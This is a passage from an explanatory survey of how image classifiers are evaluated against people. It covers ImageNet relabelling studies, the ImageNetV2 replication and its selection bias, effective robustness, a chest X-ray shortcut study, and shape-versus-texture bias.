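*Are we done with ImageNet?* reports a similar test by a team from Google Brain and DeepMind. They calculated how often a model would match the official label if it picked at random among all the labels that reviewers judged valid. For "desktop computer" this was 29.9%, since 87% of those pictures also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard. Two strong models scored 71.1%, and an older one, VGG-16, scored 60.0%. The team concluded that a significant fraction of the progress on ImageNet came from exploiting biases in the labelling. Random choice is a weak standard, though, because a person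 asked to name one thing on a desk might well say "computer". The 650 images are better evidence because people did make a choice there and chose something else.

### Relabelling the validation set

The same team collected new labels for the whole validation set, starting with suggestions from 19 models. Five computer vision experts labelled 256 images, and the team used those labels to find six models whose suggestions together covered 97.1% of the valid labels. This reduced the average number of suggestions per image from 13 to 7.4. Where the models all agreed with the official label, the team kept it without human review.

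Five raters reviewed each of the other 24,889 images, seeing up to eight labels at once and answering "yes", "no" or "maybe" to each. The team gave more weight to raters who seemed more reliable. For animals, the team also counted the official label as a sixth rater's vote, because telling species apart often takes an expert. The final set had 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team dropped the remaining 3,163 images because they had no valid label. Multi-label accuracy on this set is known as ReaL accuracy, short for "reassessed labels".

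Early progress on ImageNet carried over well to the new labels, but later progress carried over less. Each extra point of accuracy on the official labels came with 0.86 of a point on the new ones among the less accurate half of the models, and only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

The team also tested whether each model or the official labels better matched what people accept. They took the images on which the two disagreed and raters had accepted only one of the two answers, then counted how often it was the model's. On these images, raters accepted the official labels clearly more often than the answers of early models, but less often than those of the best models of 2020. A combination of the three best models matched 89.0% of the official labels and had a ReaL accuracy of 91.2%, higher than that of the official labels.

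These results are compatible because the official labels are fixed. A model that keeps improving by the raters' standard will eventually score higher than the labels on that standard, even if only about half of each further gain on the official score carries over. By 2020, a higher ImageNet score still meant better agreement with reviewers, but much less reliably than before.

### Reviewing every remaining mistake

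Crowd workers struggle with the hardest images, so Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, did the reviewing themselves. They studied ViT-3B, a three-billion-parameter model that matched the official label on 89.5% of validation images. An earlier panel of experts had listed the valid labels for 20,000 of the images. The model's multi-label accuracy against those lists was 96.3%, which left 676 apparent mistakes.

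A panel of five reviewed all 676 of the model's mistakes, using a guide to the categories, other images from the same category and web searches. In 221 cases no earlier model had given the same answer, so nobody had judged it before. All five assessed these and discussed every image on which they disagreed. They sided with the model or rejected the official label in 140 of the 221. After reviewing the rest again, they removed 298 of the 676 (44%) from the list of mistakes, including some they considered unclear. In one of the 298, the model had answered "bagel" for an unbaked bagel labelled "dough".

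The panel rated about 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes as "major", meaning that a person who understood the categories would find the answer obviously wrong. In one of these, the model called pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. The minor mistakes included confusing a kuvasz with a Great Pyrenees, both large white dogs. The panel attributed 13.8% of the mistakes to misleading surroundings or similar cues. For example, the model answered "desktop computer" for a desk with a mouse and a monitor but no computer. It also answered "dishwasher" for an image without one, and eight of the ten most similar training images showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view.

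Obvious mistakes were therefore a large share of all the mistakes, but the total was small. The panel counted 155 obvious mistakes, in fewer than 1% of the images. It also made a separate test of 68 images on which at least three of four strong models had made a major mistake. One newer model got 42 of the 68 right.

Exact duplicates in ImageNet show how arbitrary a single label can be. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 validation images also appear in the training set, each with a different label. ImageNet's creators had apparently removed duplicates within each category but not between categories. ViT-3B matched the official label on only 42.5% of these images, but its multi-label accuracy was 93.4% on those with reviewed labels.

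The panel then compared ViT-3B and a more accurate model, Greedy Soups, with the best of five trained people who had labelled 1,000 of the images for an earlier study.

| Multi-label accuracy | All categories | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

The models' overall lead came entirely from organisms. On objects, which need no specialist knowledge, the person was still ahead, although the lead over Greedy Soups was only one or two photographs. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the person. The panel reviewed images that the models had got wrong, so if the earlier experts had wrongly rejected one of the person's answers, it would usually still have counted as a mistake. The panel also didn't look for images where the models had repeated a wrong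 official label.

### The relabelling of 2026

Two recent projects by a group at the Czech Technical University in Prague relied less on crowd workers. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues relabelled the validation images of 625 ImageNet categories, leaving out most wildlife that only specialists can identify. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues extended the work to all 1,000 categories. They trained seven annotators, who studied related categories together and wrote definitions based on the images before labelling anything. They found that about 12% of the official labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any ImageNet category.

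Volkov and colleagues found more than one valid label for a third of the images, compared with 21.6% in the annotations by Tsipras and colleagues and 14.9% in the ReaL set. Much of the difference comes from the instructions given to annotators. Volkov and colleagues first asked for every visible object, but the labels then depended on how hard each annotator looked, so they changed the rule to objects that stand out at first sight. High multi-label accuracy is easier to achieve when more labels count as valid, so scores on different label sets are not comparable.

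The corrections raised some models' scores much more than others'. EVA-02, one of the most accurate models trained on ImageNet's own labels, gained almost nothing. GPT-5.4, a general language model that also accepts images, gained five points. It wrote a free-form description of each image, and a program matched the description to the nearest category.

| Accuracy | GPT-5.4 | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|
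| Original labels | 72.5% | 91.3% |
| New labels | 77.6% | 91.4% |
| New labels, images with one valid label, the same as the original | 80.9% | 96.9% |
| New labels, images with one valid label, different from the original | 46.1% | 35.6% |

EVA-02 was far ahead on images whose original label was right, but behind on those whose original label was wrong. Kisel and colleagues had found the same pattern across 13 models. EVA-02 ranked first of the 13 overall, but twelfth on images whose only valid label differed from the original. InternVL3.5, another language model that accepts images, ranked eleventh overall and first on those images.

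The published figures give a minimum for how often EVA-02 repeated a wrong label. It matched the original label on about 43,900 of the 48,114 images that show any valid category. At most about 42,600 of these matches can come from images whose original label was right, so 1,300 or more must come from the 4,150 images whose original label the annotators rejected. EVA-02 therefore gave the rejected label on roughly a third or more of those images. With 1,000 categories to choose from, that cannot be chance. The model may have learned ImageNet's labelling errors from the training set, but some of these photographs would mislead anyone, so the model and the person who first labelled the picture could both have mistaken an object for something it resembles.

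Volkov and colleagues also marked objects that a person notices immediately. On 668 images with several valid labels, GPT-5.4 named such an object 78.1% of the time and EVA-02 76.7%. But across all images with several labels, EVA-02 was about 14 percentage points better than GPT-5.4 at naming any valid object. The comparison is rough because the two sets of images differ, but it suggests that EVA-02's large lead in accuracy does not extend to picking the object that people would pick.

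Choosing test images that models get wrong also selects for errors in the answer key, so low scores on such a test exaggerate how far models fall short of people. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports an audit of images that one of these tests, ImageNet-Hard, took from the validation set. According to annotations by Volkov and colleagues, 32% of 5,464 such images had no correct label.

### Who proposes the labels and who judges them

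In both relabelling studies of 2020, reviewers judged only the official label and labels that models had proposed. If every model missed an object, reviewers could not add it. If the models agreed with a wrong official label, the ReaL procedure left the label in place and counted their answers as correct. *Hard or Mislabeled?* notes that ReaL can miss errors for this reason.

This favours the models that supplied the suggestions and can put other models and people at a disadvantage. Before the panel's review, ViT-3B had lost credit for many good answers because no earlier model had given them. A person with an unusual but correct answer would lose credit in the same way. This advantage does not fully explain why models beat the official labels in 2020, because one of those models, Noisy Student, was not among the 19 that supplied suggestions.

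Suggestions can also influence reviewers. The annotators in Prague could see OpenCLIP's guesses while they worked. Kisel and colleagues later took images whose original label the annotators had rejected and on which GPT-4o, an older relative of GPT-5.4, disagreed with the new label. They showed the annotators the competing answers without saying where each came from. In about half of the cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. The annotators had probably overlooked things that the model had found, but Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that a plausible suggestion may also have swayed them. If so, some of the language models' advantage on the corrected images may come from how the annotators worked.

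Reviewers are also limited by what they know. One validation image labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same to a non-expert. Volkov and colleagues confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Crowd workers given both names could only have guessed, so they could not have reliably credited a model that correctly answered "sidewinder". Tsipras and colleagues therefore warn that once non-experts find a model's answers as good as the official labels, their judgements can no longer show whether further gains are real or come from fitting ImageNet more closely.

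Even an expert who confirms an answer does not learn how the model reached it. ViT-3B answered "taxi cab" for a yellow car with no other obvious sign of being a taxi. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, worked out which city it was in, found pictures of taxis there with the same make and number plate design, and marked the answer correct. The panel would have given the same verdict whether the model had relied on similar details or only on the yellow paint.

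## New test sets: where models lose accuracy and people do not

Unlike reviewing a model's answers, testing it on photographs from an independent source can reveal whether it relies on something like the breeder's kennel wall. But the model might also lose accuracy because the new photographs are harder, so the comparison is more informative if people label both sets too.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

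*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* repeated the process that had produced ImageNet's validation set. It took pictures uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr at about the same time as the originals and showed them to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48. At least ten workers judged each picture. The grids also included original validation images, so that selection frequency, the share of workers who selected a picture as matching its category, could be measured in the same way for old and new pictures. For each category, the paper drew ten new pictures whose selection frequencies followed the same distribution as those of the originals, and removed any found to have a wrong label. The resulting set of 10,000 images is called ImageNetV2.

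Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, which won the 2012 competition, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With five guesses per image, the best model fell from 96% to 90%, a drop the team equates to about five years of progress.

Chance cannot explain a drop of this size, because 10,000 images are enough to measure accuracy to within about one point. The team also considered overfitting to the test set. Researchers had spent years choosing between versions of their models by their scores on the same 50,000 validation images, so their choices might have suited those images in particular. In that case later models, which came after more rounds of tuning, should have improved less on the new images than on the old ones. In fact they improved slightly more:

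new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A model that is ten points better on the original images is about eleven points better on ImageNetV2, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The team thought accuracy fell more likely because the new photographs differed from the old ones in some way they had failed to control than because of tuning, though tuning might have lowered every model's accuracy on new images by the same few points without changing the slope.

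The researchers had reason to suspect that the way workers picked images had affected the results. They built two more test sets from the same Flickr pictures, which differed from ImageNetV2 only in how many workers had to pick an image for it to be included.

| How the team chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images (ImageNetV2) | 73% | −11.8 points |
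| Picked by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Picked most often in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The original images had an average selection frequency of 71% in the same experiment. The team had checked the labels in all three sets, yet the choice of images changed the average accuracy by 14 points. The weakest and strongest networks they tested from the years after AlexNet differed by about the same amount.

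Models evidently label a picture correctly more often when more workers confirm its label. If the same is true of people, a lower score on ImageNetV2 is no sign that a model relies on the wrong features. The team ran a small check with CIFAR-10. They had also built a new test set of 2,000 images for it, on which models lost between 3 and 15 points. They took roughly the 5% of images in each set that the most models got wrong, mixed them together and gave them to nine graduate students. Four did better on the old images and five on the new ones, and on average the students scored 0.8 points higher on the new ones. This is weak evidence that the new images were no harder for people, because only 115 of the images were new and the check could easily have missed a real difference of several points.

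### Five people label both sets

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) compared models with five people, called A to E, on ImageNet itself. Labellers A, B and C first reviewed all 182,597 different answers that 72 models had given for 40,683 images, about half from the original validation set and half from the three new sets. Their judgements gave each image a list of valid labels, so that the study could use multi-label accuracy.

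After a six-month break, all five trained for the test on other images from the original validation set, and on none from ImageNetV2. They practised on groups whose members are easy to confuse, such as terriers, monkeys and rays, and wrote a guide with entries for 431 categories. A dog-show judge with 20 years of experience helped with the hardest breeds.

In the test, each person labelled 1,000 original ImageNet images and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, shuffled together, over four weeks. They could consult the guide and 100 training photographs of each category. The median time per image was 26 seconds, but the longest was 40 minutes. Up to this point, the answer key covered only labels that some model had suggested, so the labellers reviewed the test images again. For this review, human and model answers were mixed together, and the labellers had no access to their own earlier answers.

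The table gives multi-label accuracy for the five people and three of the models. ResNet-50 is a widely used older network. AdvProp and FixRes were among the best models of early 2020, and FixRes was trained on a billion Instagram photographs before it was trained on ImageNet. Because of rounding, the changes shown can differ by 0.1 from the differences between the scores shown.

| | Original, all images | ImageNetV2, all images | Change | Original, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
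|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | −8.4 | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | −5.3 | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | −5.9 | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Labeller A | 91.9% | 91.1% | −0.8 | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Labeller B | 94.7% | 93.9% | −0.8 | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Labeller C | 96.2% | 96.7% | +0.5 | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Labeller D | 95.7% | 94.8% | −0.9 | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Labeller E | 97.3% | 96.5% | −0.7 | 98.8% | 97.0% |

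Labeller D and the FixRes model make the closest pair. D was ahead by only 0.2 points on the original images but by 5.2 points on ImageNetV2. D's mistakes rose from about 43 to 52 per thousand images, while the model's rose from 45 to 104.

FixRes beat labellers A and B on the original ImageNet images, so it was "above human level" if either of them is the baseline. On ImageNetV2, all five people beat FixRes. A claim that a model has passed human accuracy on ImageNet could therefore be true of one set of photographs and false of another produced by the same procedure.

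The people were best at objects, such as tools, furniture and vehicles. Objects make up 590 of the 1,000 categories, and the other 410 are animals. Labeller C, the best at objects, beat FixRes on them by about 4 points with the original images and almost 11 points with ImageNetV2. All five people got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models got the same 27 images wrong, and 19 of these showed objects, including a cup, a nail and a spotlight.

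Shankar and colleagues do not give separate scores for animals, but we can estimate them from the overall and object scores. FixRes was right on about 96% of the original animals and 90% of the new ones, while the five people averaged about 90% on both. With about 410 animals in each set, these estimates could be off by two or three points, but the model's lead over the average labeller seems to have shrunk from around six points to almost nothing. This is surprising if the lead came from knowing more breeds, since that knowledge should be just as useful for new photographs of the same breeds. The model may be able to apply it only when the photograph is clear, or part of the lead may have come from something else.

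### Whether the comparison favours people

All five labellers co-wrote the study. Four of its six authors had built ImageNetV2, so at least three of the labellers had too. Labellers A, B and C had seen the test images while writing the answer key, and might have remembered some despite the six-month break. To guard against this, Shankar and colleagues recruited D and E, who had not seen the images. D's and E's scores fell by 0.9 and 0.7 points, much like those of A and B. A, B and C had also reviewed images from both sets, so any memory of the images should have raised both scores.

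The answer key is a more serious problem, because people who write a guide together, label images with it and then decide which labels are valid will tend to agree with one another. This probably raises the human scores relative to the models', which is a reason to give little weight to labeller E's 1.8-point lead over FixRes on the original images. It matters less for the comparison between old and new images, because the same people judged both sets by the same guide.

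A very high score also leaves little room for a drop, and several of the labellers were nearly perfect on objects. Labeller A's overall score is a useful comparison because it was lower than two of the models' scores. It fell from 91.9% to 91.1%, while AdvProp's fell from 93.6% to 88.3%.

The samples were small, but probably large enough to support the main result. With 1,000 images from each set, the change in D's score is uncertain by about 1.9 points either way, and the change in FixRes's score by about 2.3. D's true loss could therefore be nearly three points, but FixRes's was very likely at least three and a half.

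It is less clear how far the result applies to other people, because the labellers had trained for weeks and could spend as long as they liked on each picture. Shankar and colleagues suggest testing people with less training, who would score lower but might be just as steady between the old and new test sets. Results from nine students who labelled CIFAR-10 images give a little evidence that they would be.

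### A bias in how ImageNetV2 was made

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020) found that the new images were harder than the ImageNetV2 team had intended. The team had matched old and new pictures by selection frequency, but had only about ten workers' votes per picture, so each frequency was a rough estimate. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to sorting coins. Suppose one pile contains only rigged coins that always land heads, and another contains only fair ones. Someone tosses each fair coin ten times and picks out those that landed heads every time. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but each still has only a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss.

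Matching the new photographs to ImageNet's by their votes let too many doubtful pictures into the new set, for a similar reason. ImageNet's creators had already removed most of the poor pictures, but the pool from Flickr still contained plenty. A Flickr picture with nine votes out of ten was therefore more likely than an ImageNet picture with nine votes to have received that many by chance.

Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simplified case. They describe the true selection frequencies of the Flickr pictures by a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. ImageNet's pictures follow a similar curve, shifted towards higher frequencies. If n workers vote on each picture, the matched set is a mixture. A share

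n / (n + α + β)

of it is distributed like ImageNet, and the rest like the unfiltered Flickr pool. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the first share is 10/14, or 71%, so 29% of the new set is no better than the pool it came from. With 40 workers the figure falls to 9%. More votes reduce the bias, but no finite number removes it.

To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues showed each image, old or new, to 40 fresh workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas the first measurement had been slightly higher for the new images. When they repeated the matching with the ImageNetV2 team's own data but only five of the votes per picture, the models' accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise in the votes led to harder pictures being selected.

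They then estimated how models would have scored if the new images had truly matched the old ones in selection frequency. The average drop shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6 (±1.5). These figures count only the official label as correct, so one cannot subtract the difference from the multi-label scores in the table. Still, well over half of the original drop seems to come from harder images. Engstrom and colleagues mention other biases that could explain some of the rest, such as workers who select almost everything.

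The bias does not explain why people's scores held steady. At first sight it makes this more puzzling, because pictures with a lower selection frequency should have been harder for the labellers as well as for the models. Engstrom and colleagues deal only with models and do not discuss this.

One possible explanation is that the workers and the labellers had very different tasks. A worker scanning a grid of 48 pictures may miss a whippet half hidden behind a sofa, while a trained labeller who looks at that picture alone for half a minute, with a hundred whippets for comparison, may recognise it easily. Harder images would then take the labeller longer without making the labels less accurate. The timings fit this to some extent, since the median labeller needed a minute or less for 77% of the original images and 73% of the new ones.

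Time is probably not the whole explanation. On images that took the labellers a minute or less, FixRes fell from 96.2% to 92.3%, while no labeller's score changed by more than one point. Trained people seem to cope better than models with whatever makes the new pictures harder, even when they answer fairly quickly.

The critique changes what the drop shows. If the new photographs had been just like the old ones, a model could have lost accuracy on them only because it depended on peculiarities of the old test images. If they are harder, a model might lose accuracy while relying on sensible features that are difficult to make out in a poor picture, such as a terrier's ears behind a fence. The steady human scores show that the pictures still contained enough information for people to answer correctly, but not that the models had been relying on anything like the kennel wall.

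### Effective robustness and the linear trend

Because more accurate models usually do better on new images as well, a high score on ImageNetV2 may only reflect a high score on ImageNet. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate the two with a quantity they call effective robustness. They first fit a curve β to ordinary models, which gives the accuracy to expect on the new set from a given accuracy on the original one. For a model f with accuracy acc₁ on the original set and acc₂ on the new set,

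effective robustness of f = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

A model can score higher than another on the new images and still have lower effective robustness, which is its accuracy on those images minus the accuracy predicted by the straight line for ImageNetV2. For example, if one model falls from 80% on the original images to 75% on the new ones, and another falls from 90% to 76%, the line predicts 68.6% for the first and 79.7% for the second. The first model's effective robustness is +6.4 points and the second's is −3.7.

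Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that nearly all of them lay close to the curve. That included most of the models designed to be robust, such as those trained on artificially distorted pictures. Adversarially trained models were a partial exception. They rely mainly on robust features, which are closer to the features people use. On one test built from videos, in which a model must name the object correctly in every one of a run of nearly identical frames, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points. But they were less accurate to begin with, and their actual scores on that test averaged 8.5 points lower than those of the same networks without adversarial training.

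Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same regularity well beyond ImageNet. They trained and tested more than 3,000 models, on tasks that included satellite photographs from later years and animal photographs from cameras in new places. For each task they plotted accuracy on the new data against accuracy on the original data. They scaled both axes with the probit function, which turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. On this scale the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 219 models on ImageNetV2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line. On CIFAR-10, much older techniques that do not use neural networks lay on the same line as the latest networks.

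*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* offers a simple account of how such a line could arise. Suppose every image has a difficulty d and every model a skill s, and the model gets the image right with probability Φ(s − d), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the difficulties in a test set themselves follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

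Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

On the probit scale this is a straight line in s, so plotting models' accuracies on any two test sets against each other also gives a straight line. For example, suppose σ is 1 in both sets and the average difficulty rises from 0 to 0.4. A model with skill 2 falls from 92.1% to 87.1%, and one with skill 1 falls from 76.0% to 66.4%. The better model loses less, as on ImageNetV2, although neither has overfitted.

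This account assumes that the same images are difficult for all the models. If those images were difficult for people too, the five labellers would lie on the line with the models. A line through the three models in the table would put labeller D at about 90% on ImageNetV2 and labeller A at about 85%. They scored 94.8% and 91.1%, so their effective robustness was roughly five or six points. The difference between the new and old images therefore lowers accuracy considerably for models of many designs but very little for trained people. This is perhaps the best evidence in the study that people and models recognise objects differently, because it does not depend on which of them scored higher on either set.

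Only larger and more varied training sets moved models off the line on several new test sets, and only slightly. In the tests by Taori and colleagues, networks trained on a billion Instagram photographs had an effective robustness of 1.5 points. One network trained on 300 million photographs from a Google collection gained 1.1 points, but another trained on the same collection fell slightly below the line. The best example they list, trained on a larger version of ImageNet with 11,000 categories, gained 2.1 points. Miller and colleagues also found mixed effects. Models trained first on ImageNet followed a different line from other models on the wildlife photographs, but the same line on CIFAR-10 and the satellite photographs.

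All these models date from 2021 or earlier, and nearly all had a final round of training on the data for the test they were given. If a model is instead trained only on web pictures and their captions, the original ImageNet validation images are as new to it as those in ImageNetV2, unless its training data happened to include them. If such a model lost as much accuracy on ImageNetV2 as the others, the most likely cause would be harder pictures. A much smaller loss would suggest that the others depended on something particular to ImageNet. The comparison would need a check for copies in the training data, since both sets came from the web and have been public for years.

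The line also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found weaker trends for some artificial distortions, for the wildlife photographs when they split the collection differently, and for tissue samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy training data and many irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with higher scores on the original data do worse on new data. They report that shortcut features can have the same effect by crowding out the more complex features that matter for the task. A study of chest X-rays found a clear case of this.

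### X-rays from another hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

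A network trained to detect pneumonia in images from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two places and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. The Indiana figure is uncertain because only 39 of those patients' images showed pneumonia, but even the top of its likely range, 0.885, is below 0.931.

The two training hospitals differed greatly in how common pneumonia was. Mount Sinai's reports mentioned it for 34.2% of the X-rays, and the NIH's for 1.2%. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would have given an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily have learned to do this. When Zech and colleagues trained one to name the hospital from the X-ray, it was right for over 99.9% of the images from both places. One cue was the small marker that shows which side of the body is which.

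The network's results within each hospital support this explanation. Its AUC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 for NIH patients alone, so it was no better at comparing patients within either training hospital than it was in Indiana, where its AUC was 0.815. It reached 0.931 when the two groups were mixed because knowing the hospital helps there, and its AUC fell in Indiana mostly because it lost that help. Testing each hospital separately would have exposed the problem without any images from Indiana.

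It is reasonable to consider the hospital. A doctor who knows that a third of the X-rays on her ward show pneumonia will rightly be quicker to suspect it. But she already knows which ward she is on, and wants to use the model to identify which of her patients are ill. The hospital doesn't help with that, because it is the same for all of them.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built new training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about equally well on new patients from those hospitals and on patients from Indiana. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, the network's score rose on new patients from the training hospitals and fell on patients from Indiana. This is the reversal that Sanyal and colleagues describe,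 in which a higher score on the original data goes with a lower score on new data.

Later results for the tissue samples show that a model's accuracy on familiar hospitals can be a poor guide to its accuracy at a new one. The task was to decide whether a small patch of tissue contained any tumour, and hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph their slides. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from 50%, which is no better than guessing between the two answers, to 95% at a new hospital. The differences remained when the team averaged each model over ten training runs. Stronger data augmentation, which means varying the training images more, narrowed the range considerably but did not eliminate it.

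Zech and colleagues could trace the lost accuracy to the hospital because they knew where each X-ray came from and could change the rates of pneumonia. The ImageNetV2 team had no such variable to change. The drop shows that part of the models' accuracy depended on how the original photographs were chosen, but not which features were responsible. The team suggests object size, photographic filters and unusual poses as possible causes. For CIFAR-10, they trained networks to tell new images from old ones, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

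## Distorted images: from people ahead to models ahead

A researcher who blurs a photograph or removes its colour knows exactly what has changed, unlike the ImageNetV2 team. If people label the same altered images, their scores show how hard the change makes the task for them.

### The model-vs-human test

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) presents a test of this kind, called model-vs-human. It has 17 sets of altered images. Twelve apply a distortion such as noise, low contrast, rotation or false colours, most of them at several strengths. The other five contain sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs redone in the style of a painting, and images that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another.

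Every image belongs to one of 16 everyday categories, such as bear, chair and truck. The team chose broad categories because people cannot pick from a list of 1,000, and most cannot name a hundred dog breeds. For a model trained on ImageNet, the team averaged its probabilities for all the breeds to get a probability for "dog", so knowledge of breeds is little help on this test.

Ninety people took part in a darkened laboratory, and four to ten of them labelled each of the 17 image sets. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and then clicked on a category. The team collected 85,120 answers and tested 52 models. The table gives the average accuracy of some of the models across all the sets, and the human average that Wolff and colleagues report for the same test.

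| | Training images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% |
| ViT-L, larger training set | 14 million | 73.3% |
| People | – | 72% |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 55.9% |
| AlexNet | 1.2 million | 43.4% |

Only two of the 52 models were more accurate overall than the average person, but the best models beat people on 12 of the 17 sets. People stayed ahead on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred photographs and images with conflicting shape and surface. Most of these lack the fine surface detail of a photograph, which suggests that models depended on it more than people did. The repainted photographs are an exception, because models did better than people on them although they also lose their original surface. Adding training data improved accuracy more than any change in network design.

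The models had some advantages over the participants. Geirhos and colleagues note that CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures on the web, had probably seen many greyscale and low-contrast images. According to Wolff and colleagues, the photographs used for the twelve distortions come from ImageNet's training set. If so, most of the models had already learned the correct labels for the undistorted photographs, while the participants were seeing the pictures for the first time.

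### Why people saw each image so briefly

Most of the models process an image in a single pass from pixels to answer. The human brain also sends signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones, which takes time. The 200-millisecond display and the noise pattern that follows it limit this feedback, so people, like the models, have to rely mostly on a single pass. People who look for longer also move their eyes around the picture, and Wolff and colleagues argue that the task then involves visual reasoning as well as perception.

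This comparison is fair for testing whether a model works like the first stage of human vision. It is less fair for a claim about human judgement, because a person who is unsure what a picture shows will normally look again. The 72% baseline comes from brief glimpses, so Geirhos and colleagues claim only that the best models exceed "human feedforward performance", and they say that people might score higher with more time.

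### Shape against texture

The images with conflicting shape and surface texture come from an earlier experiment, reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). (Most image models at the time were CNNs, or convolutional neural networks.) Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues wanted to know whether shape or texture decides the answer. They had found that networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, but that might only have been because the networks had never seen such pictures. They needed images that looked roughly like photographs but whose shape and texture pointed to different answers.

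The researchers made the images with style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. One image had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant, with a probability of 64%. The full set has 1,280 images, made from objects and textures that all four networks in the experiment could recognise separately. Ten people labelled them after being told that there was no right or wrong answer.

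Shape bias is the share of answers that follow the shape, among those that follow either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

Here nₛ is the number of answers that name the shape's category, and nₜ is the number that name the texture's category. Answers that name neither, such as "boat" for the elephant-skinned cat, do not count.

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
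| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Geirhos and colleagues also tested a network that can process only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and has no information about how they fit together. With five guesses per image, it still reached 70.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. A patch that small cannot contain the outline of a cat, so a network can get most of a good ImageNet score without recognising the overall shape of anything.

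The preference for texture came from the training images, not the design of the network. When the team repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81% and handled every distortion except blur better than the ordinary version. The team concluded that relying on shape makes a model robust and may explain why people cope so well with distorted images.

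The 2021 test gives reason to doubt that shape bias is enough, since it shows that a network's preference for shape can become more human-like while its ability to cope with distortion becomes less so. The test included versions of ResNet-50 with increasing amounts of adversarial training against tiny changes to the pixels. Shape bias rose with the amount of this training, but the most heavily trained version averaged 50.1% on the altered images, against 54.5% for the version without it. Rotating the images by 90 degrees was especially damaging.

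### What shape bias leaves out

Later models have a much higher shape bias. Wolff and colleagues list 87% for ViT-22B, a very large network, and 99%, slightly above the human figure, for Imagen, an image generator adapted to classify pictures. But shape bias does not take accuracy into account. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that names the shape in 8% of images, the texture in 2% and neither in the rest. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as that of a model that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Shape bias can also rise simply because a model has become worse at recognising textures.

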